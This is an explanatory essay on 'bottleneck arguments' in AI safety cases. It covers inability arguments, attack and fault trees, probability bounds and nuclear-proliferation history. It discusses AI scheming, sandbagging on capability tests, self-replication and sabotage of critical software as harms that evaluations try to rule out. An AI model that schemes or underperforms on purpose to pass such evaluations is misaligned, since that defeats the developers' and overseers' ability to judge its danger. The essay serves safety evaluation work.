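# Bottleneck arguments: can one step an AI model cannot perform rule out a dangerous capability?

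## What is a bottleneck argument, and what is it meant to prove?

A bottleneck argument is an argument that an AI model cannot bring about some harm because every way of causing the harm passes through one step, and that step is out of reach. With H for the harm and S for the step, it has three lines:

1. Every route to H needs S.
2. S will not happen.
3. So H will not happen.

A route is a set of steps that together would produce the harm. A step is necessary if every route contains it, whoever or whatever performs it. The argument has a valid form, modus tollens, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the two premises.

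In one common version, H is an attack with a biological weapon and S is hands-on laboratory work. A chatbot can explain a technique but cannot carry it out, and much laboratory skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and find hard to put into words. The argument is that a user without that skill will fail, however much biology the model can explain. In another version, S is large-scale compute, the computing work that goes into training or running AI models. H might be a model training a more powerful successor outside anyone's control. Training the most capable models requires data centres, which the model does not have.

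### Safety cases and inability arguments

Bottleneck arguments matter most when a developer has to decide whether to release a model and justify the decision to others. One way to justify it is with a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. A safety case includes objectives (for instance, a ceiling on the yearly probability of a mass-casualty event), an argument that the system meets them, the supporting evidence, and the conditions under which all this holds. The developer bears the burden of proof, so the system counts as unsafe until someone makes a convincing argument that it is safe.

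Safety cases were first used in energy, petrochemicals and transport, after accidents between the 1960s and 1980s cast doubt on the older practice of checking a design against fixed rules. They are harder to apply to AI. As Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, engineers specify an aircraft's control system in advance, whereas developers discover what an AI model can do after training it. A safety case for a model therefore relies heavily on tests of the model's behaviour.

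In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) sorted arguments that an AI system is safe into four kinds, which they illustrated with a robber and a diamond. The diamond may be safe because the robber is an infant (inability), because he is in jail (control), because he does not steal (trustworthiness), or because the head of the security firm vouches for it (deference). An inability argument claims that a system is safe because it could not cause the harm even without safeguards. Clymer and colleagues require this claim to hold even for a system on unmonitored servers with substantial computing resources.

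A bottleneck argument is usually a simpler way to make an inability argument. The developer shows that the system fails at one step that all the strategies share, rather than showing that it fails at every strategy. But the argument can also depend on facts about the world outside the model. The laboratory version depends partly on who can get into a laboratory, and that can change even if the model doesn't.

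### From a broad claim to a test result

Clymer and colleagues also gave inability arguments a standard structure. A red team, a group that thinks and acts like an adversary, lists strategies by which users or the AI system itself could cause the harm. For each strategy, it designs a proxy task, a safe stand-in chosen so that a system that fails it could not carry out the strategy. In one of their examples, the strategy is for a system to earn money and copy itself across the internet, and the proxy task is to open an account on an online labour marketplace by itself. The developer then fine-tunes the system for the task, typically by training it further on examples of people doing the task, and tests it again.

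If the system still fails, the developer must also show that fine-tuning reliably brings out any ability the system has, and that the red team is roughly as good at finding strategies as the users and AI systems it stands in for. The developer must also show that the system will keep failing for as long as it is in use, even as it learns or as people modify it.

Evaluators fine-tune the system because a failed test proves little by itself. A poor prompt can hide an ability, and a more advanced system might underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Even after fine-tuning, failure doesn't rule out the ability, since the system may be able to do the task by a method not in the human examples.

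A developer who concludes that a system cannot carry out a strategy because it fails a proxy task is relying on a bottleneck premise, which is that the strategy requires whatever the task measures. A system with another way of earning money could fail to open the marketplace account without being hindered.

Later in 2024, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues worked out a detailed inability argument for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. Their notation splits a broad claim into narrower ones until a test result can support each directly. Some splits divide a claim into parts, such as one claim for each attack scenario. Others replace a claim about the real world with a claim about something similar that people can test. Each split depends on a side-claim, which is the assumption that justifies it. A simplified version of one branch of the template follows.

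| Level | Claim | Side-claim |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk | Conventional and novel attacks together make up all attacks |
| Risk model | The model cannot lift a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice in finding and exploiting weaknesses in critical infrastructure | The developer has chosen the right scenarios |
| Proxy task | The model stays below the apprentice threshold on two sets of security exercises | The exercises and thresholds reflect real conditions |
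| Evaluation | The model scored below the threshold in a particular test set-up | The testers drew out its full ability |

In the branch for novel attacks, the template relies instead on monitoring after release and a plan for taking the model offline, because nobody can write a test for an attack that nobody has imagined. Goemans and colleagues also attach "defeaters" to the claims, which are reasons a claim might fail despite its evidence. For example, evaluators under commercial pressure may pick exercises that the model happens to do badly on.

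Developers who follow the template need to test at least the easiest conventional scenarios, but not every one. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which helped to write the template, reasons in its *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* that a system incapable of the easiest harmful actions is very likely incapable of harder ones. This approach reduces testing by ranking the routes by difficulty, so it works only if the ranking holds for the model as well as for people. A bottleneck argument needs no ranking, but it does need a step that all the routes share.

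### What others have built on these templates

Both 2024 papers outlined safety cases but did not complete one. Feakins (2026) notes in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the safety policies of leading developers and international research agendas now include safety cases. Lee and colleagues have generalised the cyber template and similar templates into a library of reusable parts, including patterns for systems that keep changing after approval.

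In 2025, Google DeepMind published an inability case for a real model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. It argued that the model could not cause severe damage by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that a model would need both the stealth of a top human and situational awareness, roughly an understanding of its own position and surroundings, to cause such damage. It then used test results to argue that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities. This is a bottleneck argument with two bottlenecks, because lacking either ability would be enough to rule out the harm.

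A six-person team reviewed that case part-time for three months. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues praised its clarity but concluded that DeepMind had not established the need for top human-level stealth. They cited the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when one faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows machines, and the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million in 2012 when a bad software deployment sent out over four million orders in 45 minutes. These cases show that ordinary checks can let through a single change that causes severe harm, contrary to DeepMind's premise. They do not show that a clumsy saboteur would get past such checks, because both were accidents.

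The reviewers also objected that DeepMind had tested the model by itself, while staff would use it with tools, memory and accumulated context, which can add to its abilities. They judged the stealth results moderate support for the claim that Gemini does badly on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it would lack the ability in use. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), a follow-up by Barrett, Bloomfield and others, uses DeepMind's case as a starting component for a trial safety case about a fictional robotics company.

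### Why one test is attractive

AISI observes that anyone who uses a capability test to show that a system is safe is implicitly making an inability argument. Goemans and colleagues call this the simplest and best understood argument of its kind. The bottleneck form looks simpler still. Clymer and colleagues single out the standard structure's requirement about the red team as hard to justify, because no team will think of everything. If all routes pass through S, it seems a developer can test S instead of continuing to list routes. S may also be safe to test. For example, researchers can watch novices attempt harmless laboratory work, whereas they could not ask volunteers to make a weapon.

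The argument saves less work than it seems to, because line 1 is a claim about every route, including the ones the red team missed. A developer who has not listed all the routes needs some other reason to believe that they all contain S. Relying on the fact that every route the team thought of contains S brings back the original problem.

Any inability argument will also eventually fail as AI systems become more capable. Clymer and colleagues rate tests of dangerous capabilities as strong on the confidence they can give but weak on scalability, because a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some dangerous abilities too. They advise developers to show a margin of safety, for example by showing that the system fails at much easier versions of the task. AISI likewise expects confidence in the argument to fall as test results approach the danger threshold, because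 small doubts about the tests then begin to matter.

### What "cannot" can mean

"The model cannot do S" is an ambiguous sentence. People use it for at least three claims, and evidence for one of them is often poor evidence for another:

- On the solo reading, the model cannot do S by itself.
- On the assisted reading, a person using the model cannot do S.
- On the budget reading, S is out of reach of anything the model could build, buy or persuade others to do within a resource budget, meaning the money, time, compute and help that the claim assumes are available.

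An automated test, in which the model works through a task without a human partner, provides evidence about the solo reading. Testing the assisted reading requires an uplift experiment, which measures how much better people do a task with the model than with other resources alone. Neither settles the budget reading, which line 2 requires because a necessary step counts as done no matter who or what does it.

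The readings can differ widely, as a Connect Four experiment in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) shows. A language model that chose its moves directly played against a program built around code the same model had written. Given the rules and some sample games, the model had produced a working simulation of the game, which a standard search method used to look ahead and pick moves. The program won 29 to 1. All the model calls in the paper cost about $2.

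Let S be "beat this language model at Connect Four 29 times out of 30". The model cannot do that by choosing moves itself, since it would win only about half its games against an equal. The solo reading is therefore true, but the budget reading is false, because two dollars plus some ordinary computing is enough to achieve S. Researchers chose the approach and supplied the search method, so the model did not find this detour unprompted. But the method is public and dates from 2006, and any realistic budget would include it. The result is not limited to Connect Four. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Murphy and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tried the approach on ten games, four of them newly invented, and it matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro's direct play in nine.

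The same distinction applies to the laboratory version. In June 2025 OpenAI expected its upcoming models to be able to give novices meaningful help towards biological or chemical threats. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) states that physical access to laboratories and sensitive materials "remains a barrier—however those barriers are not absolute". Such a barrier increases the money, time and help needed for S, and whether it stops anyone depends on how much of each they have. OpenAI also acknowledged that its capability assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would get to a weapon, and it prepared safeguards for the new models without waiting to find out whether those assumptions were right.

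Eight months later, OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) described an experiment that a solo reading would have ruled out, because GPT-5 cannot do physical work itself. The model designed experiments on a benign method of making proteins. A cloud laboratory, where robots carry out work that customers order through software, ran them. Over six rounds the laboratory tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures, and the cost of making one test protein fell by 40%. People still handled the reagents and oversaw improvements to the protocol, and the firm that ran the laboratory, Ginkgo Bioworks, was a willing partner. The experiment shows that a language model can get laboratory work done when it has a contract with a laboratory and the help of skilled staff. It does not show what a lone user with bad intentions could arrange.

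Claims about compute also need a stated budget. The AI agents in *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) had ten hours and four graphics processors to improve a small language model by post-training, the tuning that follows a model's main training run. They did the work reliably, though they tended to settle on one strategy and refine it rather than try others. So "AI can train AI" is true for post-training a small model on that budget. We can infer little from this result about training a frontier model from scratch, where compute is supposed to be the bottleneck.

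Buhl and colleagues show how a developer might write such limits into a safety case. Their sketch of an inability case for a large model allows for a year of expected gains from better prompting and supporting software, and for additional training with over 10% of the compute used in the original pre-training. If actual improvements exceed what the case allows for, it lapses and the developer has to write a new one.

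## When does one missing step block every route?

One missing step rules out a harm only if no route gets around it, so it helps to draw the routes. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) gave security engineers a way to do this. An attacker's goal goes at the top of a tree and splits into smaller goals. An OR node requires any one of its smaller goals to succeed, while an AND node requires all of them. Schneier's main example is opening a safe. The top node is an OR because a thief can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open or arrange for a faulty installation. Learning the combination by eavesdropping is an AND because the thief has to listen in on the owner and the owner has to say the combination.

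Two rules determine which nodes in the tree are possible, starting from judgements about single steps. An OR node is possible if at least one of its branches is possible, and an AND node is possible only if all of its branches are. A step that nobody can do therefore makes an AND node directly above it impossible, but an OR node is still possible if another of its branches is.

Suppose a harm requires design, production and delivery, and the attacker can carry out production through their own skill, hired help or an automated facility. That gives three routes, which differ only in how production happens.

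| What is missing | Routes left | Is the harm blocked? |
|---|---|---|
| Design | None | Yes |
| Production | None | Yes |
| Delivery | None | Yes |
| Own skill | Two, through hired help or an automated facility | No |
| Own skill and hired help | One, through an automated facility | No |
| Own skill, hired help and the automated facility | None | Yes |

A single-step cut is a step whose removal blocks every route to the harm. Production is a single-step cut in this tree, but the actor's own laboratory skill is not, because the tree includes routes where hired staff or machines do the laboratory work. Whether they could do so in practice is an empirical question that the tree does not answer.

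### Cut sets and necessary steps

The word "cut" comes from fault-tree analysis, which engineers use to trace how a system could fail. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), written for NASA, defines a cut set as a set of basic events that cause the event at the top of the tree if they all occur. A cut set is minimal if removing any event from it leaves a set that is no longer a cut set.

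To apply this to a bottleneck, we put "the attempt fails" at the top, which turns every AND into an OR and every OR into an AND. The attempt fails if design, production, or delivery fails, but production fails only if own skill, hired help, and the automated facility all fail. So the minimal cut sets are the failure of design, the failure of delivery, and the combined failure of all three ways of producing, even though production is named as a single step.

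The terms change if the tree's top event is the harm itself. A cut set is then a complete route to the harm, and the handbook's term for a set of steps whose absence prevents the harm is a "path set". A reader who sees "cut set" in a safety document therefore has to check what the top event is. Stamatelatos and colleagues remark that analysts define the top event wrongly surprisingly often.

Automated planning, where a program searches for a sequence of actions that leads to a goal, has a close counterpart to the necessary step. *Ordered Landmarks in Planning* (Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia, 2011) defines a landmark as a fact that must be true at some point in every valid plan. In the paper's example of stacked blocks, a block must have nothing on top of it before anyone can pick it up, so its being clear is a landmark for any plan that moves it. *The LAMA Planner* (2014) also uses disjunctive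 landmarks, which are sets of facts where at least one must be true at some point. "Own skill, hired help or an automated facility" is a disjunctive landmark.

Hoffmann and colleagues proved that deciding whether a fact is a landmark is PSPACE-complete, so in the worst case it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. A tree as small as the one above is still easy to check. Their planner starts with a complete list of possible actions, which is a great advantage over real life, because adding a single action can open up a plan that skips a former landmark.

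They also note that if a task has no valid plan, every fact is a landmark, because there is no plan to serve as a counterexample. The first premise of a bottleneck argument has the same weakness. Someone who already believes that nobody can cause the harm can call any step necessary, even an irrelevant one. To avoid this, a developer has to assume that someone could do S and ask whether any route would still leave S out.

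### How broadly to describe the step

In a fault tree, the inputs to an OR node restate the output in more specific terms. In the handbook's example, a valve may be closed because of hardware failure, human error or testing. Similarly, "hired help produces it" is a narrower description of "someone produces it". The description of a step gets narrower further down the tree.

A bottleneck argument claims both that every route needs a step and that nobody can do it. The more broadly a developer describes the step, the safer the first claim is and the harder the second is to make. "The user produces it by hand" is easy to test but probably not necessary. "Somebody or something produces it" is very likely necessary, but no test of a model comes close to ruling it out. If the step is described as broadly as "someone causes the harm", it is certainly necessary, but the argument is circular.

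Changing the description of S halfway through an argument can hide this trade-off. A developer might show that every route needs production, show that the model cannot give a novice practical skill, and conclude that the harm is out of reach. Both claims may be true, but S means production in the first and the novice's own practical skill in the second, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

Schneier's discussion of PGP, a program for encrypting email, shows that attackers may be able to avoid a strong barrier. Users in the 1990s worried about whether their encryption keys were long enough, as though anyone who wanted to read their mail had to break the encryption. Schneier's tree of possible attacks also included capturing the message or the passphrase on the user's own computer, which was much easier. Longer keys would not stop an attacker who did this.

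Trees can also include costs. An OR node costs as much as its cheapest branch, and an AND node costs as much as all its branches together. In Schneier's safe example, the cheapest attack without special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. If better pay for this person raised the bribe to $80,000, the cost of opening the safe would rise only to $60,000, because threats would then be cheaper than bribery. A claim about a resource budget therefore depends on the way of doing the step that uses the fewest resources. Showing that one way needs a lot of resources is weak evidence about that minimum if the other ways are untested.

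### A bound on the probability of harm

In practice a developer is never certain of either premise. Let B mean that the step gets done, by anyone or anything, and let N mean that it is truly necessary. Either the harm happens and N is true, or the harm happens and N is false, so

P(H) = P(H and N) + P(H and not N).

If the step is necessary, the harm cannot happen unless the step gets done. The first term is therefore no larger than P(B). The second term equals P(not N) × P(H given not N). Putting these together gives

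P(H) ≤ P(B) + P(not N) × P(H given not N).

If a developer estimates a 0.001 chance that anyone completes the step, a 0.05 chance that the step is unnecessary, and a 0.1 chance of harm if it is unnecessary, then the overall chance of harm is at most 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.006. Five sixths of that bound comes from the possibility that the step is unnecessary.

These figures are invented, but they show which kind of evidence would lower the bound most. If better evidence about the step makes P(B) ten times smaller, the bound falls only from 0.006 to 0.0051. If better evidence about the routes makes P(not N) ten times smaller, it falls to 0.0015. A developer in this position who runs another round of tests on the model is working on the smaller term in the bound.

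The true probability may be far lower than this upper bound, because the harm still requires design and delivery even if someone manages production. P(H given not N) is probably the hardest of the three numbers to set, because it assumes that a route that skips the step exists, and the developer may have no idea how difficult that route is.

The trade-off over breadth also affects this bound. With P(H given not N) still at 0.1, defining the step narrowly as "the user produces it by hand" might make P(B) 0.001 and P(not N) as high as 0.9, for a bound of 0.091. Defining it broadly as "somebody or something produces it" might lower P(not N) to 0.01 but raise P(B) to 0.02, for a bound of 0.021. To reach 0.006, the developer needs both of the original low numbers to hold for the same description of the step.

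### When the argument itself may be wrong

The bound is an application of a more general point about risk estimates. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, observe that a calculation of a very small risk gives the probability of disaster only on the assumption that the calculation is right. With X for the disaster and A for "the argument is sound", the full probability is

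P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

A report might put the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is one chance in a thousand that the report's argument is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it is, the overall probability is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. For the same reason, an argument that something is impossible still leaves some probability that it will happen.

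A bottleneck argument is of this last kind. If the step is necessary and nobody performs it, the harm has probability zero. The remaining risk comes entirely from cases where a premise is false, and the bound divides that risk according to which premise fails.

Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. This is weak evidence about how often safety cases are flawed, since they are a different kind of document, but it makes a one-in-a-billion chance of error hard to believe.

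The main test case is particle physics. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in the United States, physicists considered whether it could create a form of matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. One influential analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation. That analysis took about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of error, there would be a 0.3% chance that the argument fails somewhere.

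The safety case for the collider did have a gap. It relied partly on the Earth and Moon having survived similar collisions, which cosmic rays cause all the time. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that observers could only find themselves on a planet that had survived, however rare such planets were. Their corrected estimate of the risk was still less than one in a trillion per year, so the safety case's conclusion held up.

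The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 went worse, and it is closer to a bottleneck argument that overlooks a route. The designers were experts who knew the stakes, and the physics they relied on was sound, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons. The actual yield was 15 megatons, and the omitted reaction turned out to supply most of the energy.

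Such adjustments raise the estimate because a risk stated as near zero has much more room to rise than to fall. Ord and colleagues agree that, in general, doubt about an argument could just as well mean that the risk is lower than stated. They also address the objection that their method would forbid even dropping a pencil, since no argument for safety is perfect. They reply that dropping a pencil has no plausible way of destroying the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel out. This reply does not help defend a bottleneck argument about AI, because developers make these arguments about harms that have a plausible mechanism and seem to be missing only one step.

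Extra arguments can reduce the doubt if they don't share weak points. In 2008, Giddings and Mangano argued that any black holes made by the Large Hadron Collider would decay at once. They then argued that black holes that didn't decay probably couldn't lose their electric charge, and that even stable, neutral ones would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can see. Each argument covers the case in which the previous one fails. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a legal study, Mangano later spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. The study objects that the chance of an error in such an estimate is far greater than the estimate itself.

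A safety case with two bottlenecks, such as DeepMind's case for Gemini, can gain in the same way. With the figures used earlier, a single bottleneck has at most a 0.001 + 0.05, or about 5%, chance of failing. The chance that two independent bottlenecks both fail is at most about 0.26%. The gain is smaller if one oversight could undermine both, for instance if the same team listed the routes for both or if one outside service could perform both steps.

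### The capability graph and its assumptions

Evaluators of AI models usually work with a looser picture than an AND/OR tree. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) breaks the evaluation of a dangerous capability into four steps, which evaluators often leave implicit. Evaluators draw a graph of the relevant capabilities, choose tasks that measure them, run the tasks, and combine the results into a probability that the model has the dangerous capability. The arrows in the graph stand for "dependencies or influences". Because an arrow can mean either, the graph alone does not show which capabilities the harm requires and which merely help, so someone has to add the ANDs and ORs to find a single-step cut.

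Balesni and colleagues list four assumptions behind an inability argument of this kind. A bottleneck argument changes the weight on each.

| Assumption | What has to be true | Effect of relying on one bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Complete capability set | The graph contains every capability that could let the system cause harm | The developer can leave out other capabilities, but only if no missing one opens a route around S |
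| Complete tasks | The tests cover every capability in the graph | The developer needs tests of S alone |
| Relevant tasks | Results in the tests predict what the system does in real use | More depends on this, because one set of tests carries the whole case |
| Sufficient elicitation | The tests bring out something close to the system's full ability | More depends on this, for the same reason |

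A bottleneck argument most clearly saves work on building test tasks. Balesni and colleagues say that building good tests for every capability takes a great deal of time and money, and that a model's failure at one task is often weak evidence about how it would do at another. If every route to the dangerous capability really does require the same step, a developer can put all that effort into testing whether the model can perform it.

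The argument saves less work on the capability set, because the developer still has to rule out every way around S. Balesni and colleagues report that there is no agreed procedure for ensuring that a threat model is complete.

An argument that relies on one missing capability also has no backup if the test for that capability is misleading. If a harm needs four capabilities and a model seems to lack all of them, one misleading test still leaves three other reasons for confidence. Fine-tuning can make a test misleading by hiding an ability. In a hypothetical case from Balesni and colleagues, a model that solves physics problems best by writing simulations may stop using simulations after evaluators fine-tune it only on exact derivations.

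All four assumptions concern what the system can do, while B concerns what anyone or anything can do. Balesni and colleagues touch on this difference in a footnote about arguments that a system is safe because it lacks some means of acting, such as access to a tool. These arguments get harder to make as systems become more autonomous, because a system may acquire the means without anyone intending it to.

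They also illustrate how whether a step is necessary can depend on how the harm is defined. They treat the ability to reason about scheming as a prerequisite for every harm that a scheming model could do. If H is "harm through scheming", that is close to true by definition. But they add that a malicious person, or another AI system, might fine-tune a model to plant weaknesses in critical software, even if the model could never have come up with the plan. If H is "the model sabotages critical software", someone else can supply the reasoning, so the model's inability to do it is no longer a bottleneck. A narrow description of the harm, like a broad description of the step, makes the first premise more likely to be true, but the conclusion then rules out less.

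### The opposite mistake: multiplying many guesses

A bottleneck argument rests its low probability on one step that seems nearly impossible. Multiplying the probabilities of many steps that each seem only somewhat unlikely can also produce a low probability. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He listed six stages that Trump would have to pass and gave him at best a 50% chance at each, and six 50% chances multiply to a little under 2%.

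By the following March, Trump had passed four of the six. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put it at about 75%. In a Facebook post that month, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky called this reasoning the multiple-stage fallacy and traced it to three errors:

- People multiply the wrong probabilities. The chance of passing a late stage should assume success at all the earlier ones, and people who imagine those successes change their minds less than people who see them happen.
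- People treat stages as required when there is a way around them.
- People avoid extreme numbers, so they can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages.

A low forecast in 2015 may have been reasonable. The wiki article *Multiple stage fallacy* explains that the more likely error was assuming that a candidate who had passed four stages would still have at most a 50% chance at each of the last two.

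The same errors can affect estimates of harm from AI. Someone who has completed the hardest laboratory step probably has money, patience and skilled help, and is therefore more likely to complete the rest. Cautious estimates for individual steps also compound. If a harm has ten steps and the true chance of each, given the ones before, is 90%, the chance of completing all ten is about 35%. An analyst who, out of caution, gives each step a 70% chance will estimate about 3%.

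Yudkowsky's other example was a blog post by Jeff Kaufman on cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that he had estimated each stage assuming the earlier ones had succeeded, and had left out alternative routes because he thought the ones people had suggested were far less likely than the main one. He accepted that it is very hard to imagine a run of surprising successes and fully absorb what they would imply, but he defended the method. Businesses routinely use it to estimate how many potential customers will get through each stage of a sale, and he thought it worked much better there than guessing the total. He also pointed out that two examples are not enough to show that a method usually fails.

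Kaufman is right that multiplying is valid if the stages are required and the probabilities are properly conditional. The dispute is over whether people can estimate such probabilities accurately. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), a later blog post, argues that the resulting estimates are systematically too low even when people use conditional probabilities, though its author is only 75% confident in the post's claims. Settling the dispute would require a large collection of past forecasts scored against what happened, which neither side has.

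A bottleneck argument avoids part of this dispute. If a harm requires several steps, its probability cannot exceed that of the least likely step, however the steps are related. The bound uses only that one probability instead of multiplying a chain of guesses, so a long list of steps cannot drive it down. The bound can still be wrong if an optional step is treated as required, a possibility that P(not N) measures.

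Critics of bottleneck arguments can make the reverse mistake with OR nodes. A critic might think of ten ways around a step, give each a 10% chance of working, treat them as independent, and conclude that there is about a 65% chance that at least one works. If all ten depend on the same scarce skill, the true probability could be close to 10%.

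## Is the step indispensable, or only the usual or cheapest way?

In the bound on the probability of harm, P(not N) is the chance that a supposedly necessary step is not needed. To estimate it, a developer has to ask why people think the step is necessary. The reason is usually a law of nature, the limits of present technology, an institution that controls access, or the habit of doing it a way that works or costs least.

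| What backs the claim | How the claim can fail | What evidence would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Physical law | The theory is wrong, or it covers less than people assume | Independent specialists check the theory and look for its limits |
| Present technology | Someone invents another method or gets an abandoned one to work | A paid search for other methods, repeated as tools improve |
| Institutions and gatekeepers | Someone steals what they need, finds another supplier or waits for the rules to change | Records of past thefts and evasions, and authorised attempts to get past the gatekeeper |
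| Habit | Someone has a reason to look for another way | Past cases in which people skipped the step |

These are easy to confuse because one sentence can express any of them. For example, "Nobody can do that without a laboratory" might mean that the process physically requires controlled conditions, that no machine can yet replace a laboratory, that suppliers sell only to laboratories, or that everyone who has done it so far has worked in one.

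A single past case in which someone caused the harm without the step refutes the claim that the step is indispensable. A lack of such cases is weaker evidence for the claim, since perhaps nobody has tried. A developer can also pay people to look for a bypass, meaning a route that leaves out the step, and offer a reward for finding one. It can ask outside experts to propose a bypass too, which is better than asking whether they agree that the step is necessary, because they could answer that without looking for an alternative.

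### Uranium and the 1946 control plan

Nuclear weapons are the strongest historical case of a necessary step. In March 1946, five consultants chaired by David Lilienthal submitted *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), better known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, to a US State Department committee led by Dean Acheson.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed an international authority that would own or lease all useful deposits of uranium and thorium. Its consultants did not want to rely on secrecy to stop the spread of the bomb, and without raw uranium "no amount of knowledge could possibly make an atomic bomb", as the historian Alex Wellerstein puts it in an account by Los Alamos National Laboratory.

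The case for uranium came from nuclear physics. Atomic nuclei release energy on a large scale only when very light ones join or very heavy ones split. Joining light nuclei takes conditions like those inside the sun, and the consultants saw no way to maintain them on Earth. Splitting heavy nuclei is useful only in a chain reaction, where neutrons from each split cause more splits. Uranium is the only natural material that can sustain one. Thorium can contribute, but only with a substantial amount of uranium to start from.

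The consultants did not expect later discoveries to remove the need for uranium, and eighty years after their report, none has. Hydrogen bombs, which the United States first tested in 1952, get energy from joining light nuclei, but they use a fission bomb to set off the reaction, and every fission bomb has depended on uranium somewhere in its production.

Another part of the plan rested on weaker grounds. To limit the area that inspectors had to watch, the consultants relied on what was "apparently the view of the authorities", that rich deposits form only under special geological conditions. In case this was wrong, they wanted the new authority to keep surveying for deposits and looking for ways to recover uranium from poorer sources, which amounted to a permanent search for bypasses. They also asked only for arrangements with a reasonable prospect of staying valid for "the next decade or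 two".

The report had suggested that "denaturing", or mixing an explosive material with an isotope that makes it less usable in weapons, could make some nuclear activities safe enough to license. The public misunderstood how much protection this would give, so General Leslie Groves soon called together twelve other scientists from the Manhattan Project, the wartime bomb programme he ran, to check the report. In a statement that the State Department (1946) released in April, they confirmed that uranium was a physical requirement, with no foreseeable way to release atomic energy without it. But they warned that denaturing could not provide adequate safety by itself, because it would only cause a delay. Plants like those already running at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, could reverse it, and building and using such plants would probably take one to three years.

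The twelve were not very independent. Two of them, Oppenheimer and Charles Thomas, had helped write the report, and all twelve still worked for the Manhattan Project or advised it. In December the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission (1946) agreed that uranium and thorium were the only possible raw materials, "as far as we know".

The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed on a plan of this kind. Getting uranium was a necessary step, but countries could still do it, so the second premise of a bottleneck argument was false for any country that did.

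### Can someone design a bomb without the secrets?

After World War II, many people thought that the real barrier to building a nuclear bomb was secret knowledge. In 1964 Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, a US weapons laboratory, began testing that idea directly in the Nth Country Experiment, named for the worry about which country would get the bomb next. The National Security Archive (2025) has collected what the US government has released about the experiment.

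Livermore gave the task to two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, and a third joined later. They had to produce a credible design for a weapon that would give a small country "a significant effect on their foreign relations", using only unclassified sources. The supervising committee communicated with them only in writing, because even a weapons expert's facial expression could have given something away.

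The laboratory expected the work to take a year, but it took about three years part-time. One of the physicists later recalled that James Frank, a veteran weapons designer, had said their device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the order of the Hiroshima explosion.

Livermore's experiment is a good model for testing whether a step is necessary. The lab paid capable physicists to do the work, denied them the secret design information they were supposed to need, and had experts judge the result. The physicists succeeded, so access to that information was not necessary.

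The physicists were not typical, though. Frank said that they were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates, and he doubted that just any three physicists could have done the same. They had access to Livermore's computers. Unlike the wartime scientists, they also knew that a bomb was possible and could read two decades of later research. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of what people without such training and support could do. Nobody built the device, so the experiment also doesn't settle the dispute over tacit knowledge, which concerns what people can do with written instructions.

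The experiment also did not make it easier to obtain fissile material, the material that sustains a nuclear chain reaction. The physicists assumed that their imaginary country had a weapons factory, and the largest expense was making plutonium, which reactors produce from uranium. A typical estimate for the plants was $60 million, plus about $10 million a year to run them with several hundred staff. The National Security Archive still calls access to fissile material the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons.

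### An easier way to make the material

The other main way to get bomb material is to enrich uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The Manhattan Project considered several methods, including the gas centrifuge, which separates isotopes by spinning uranium gas at high speed. According to *Zippe's Centrifuges* (Wellerstein, 2012), centrifuges were favoured at first, and in 1941 they received nearly four times as much money as gaseous diffusion, the method the project later used. But all the centrifuge work went to one physicist's laboratory at the University of Virginia, which could not get the machines to work well enough, and the project dropped them in 1944. Diffusion worked, so Americans had little reason to return to centrifuges.

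German and Austrian scientists held prisoner in the Soviet Union solved the main problems with centrifuges in the 1950s. Wellerstein draws on research by Scott Kemp, a specialist in nuclear proliferation, who found that the engineering behind their solutions all predated the Manhattan Project. On Kemp's account, centrifuges were already workable during the war, so the belief that large-scale enrichment needed a method like diffusion came more from habit than from a limit of technology.

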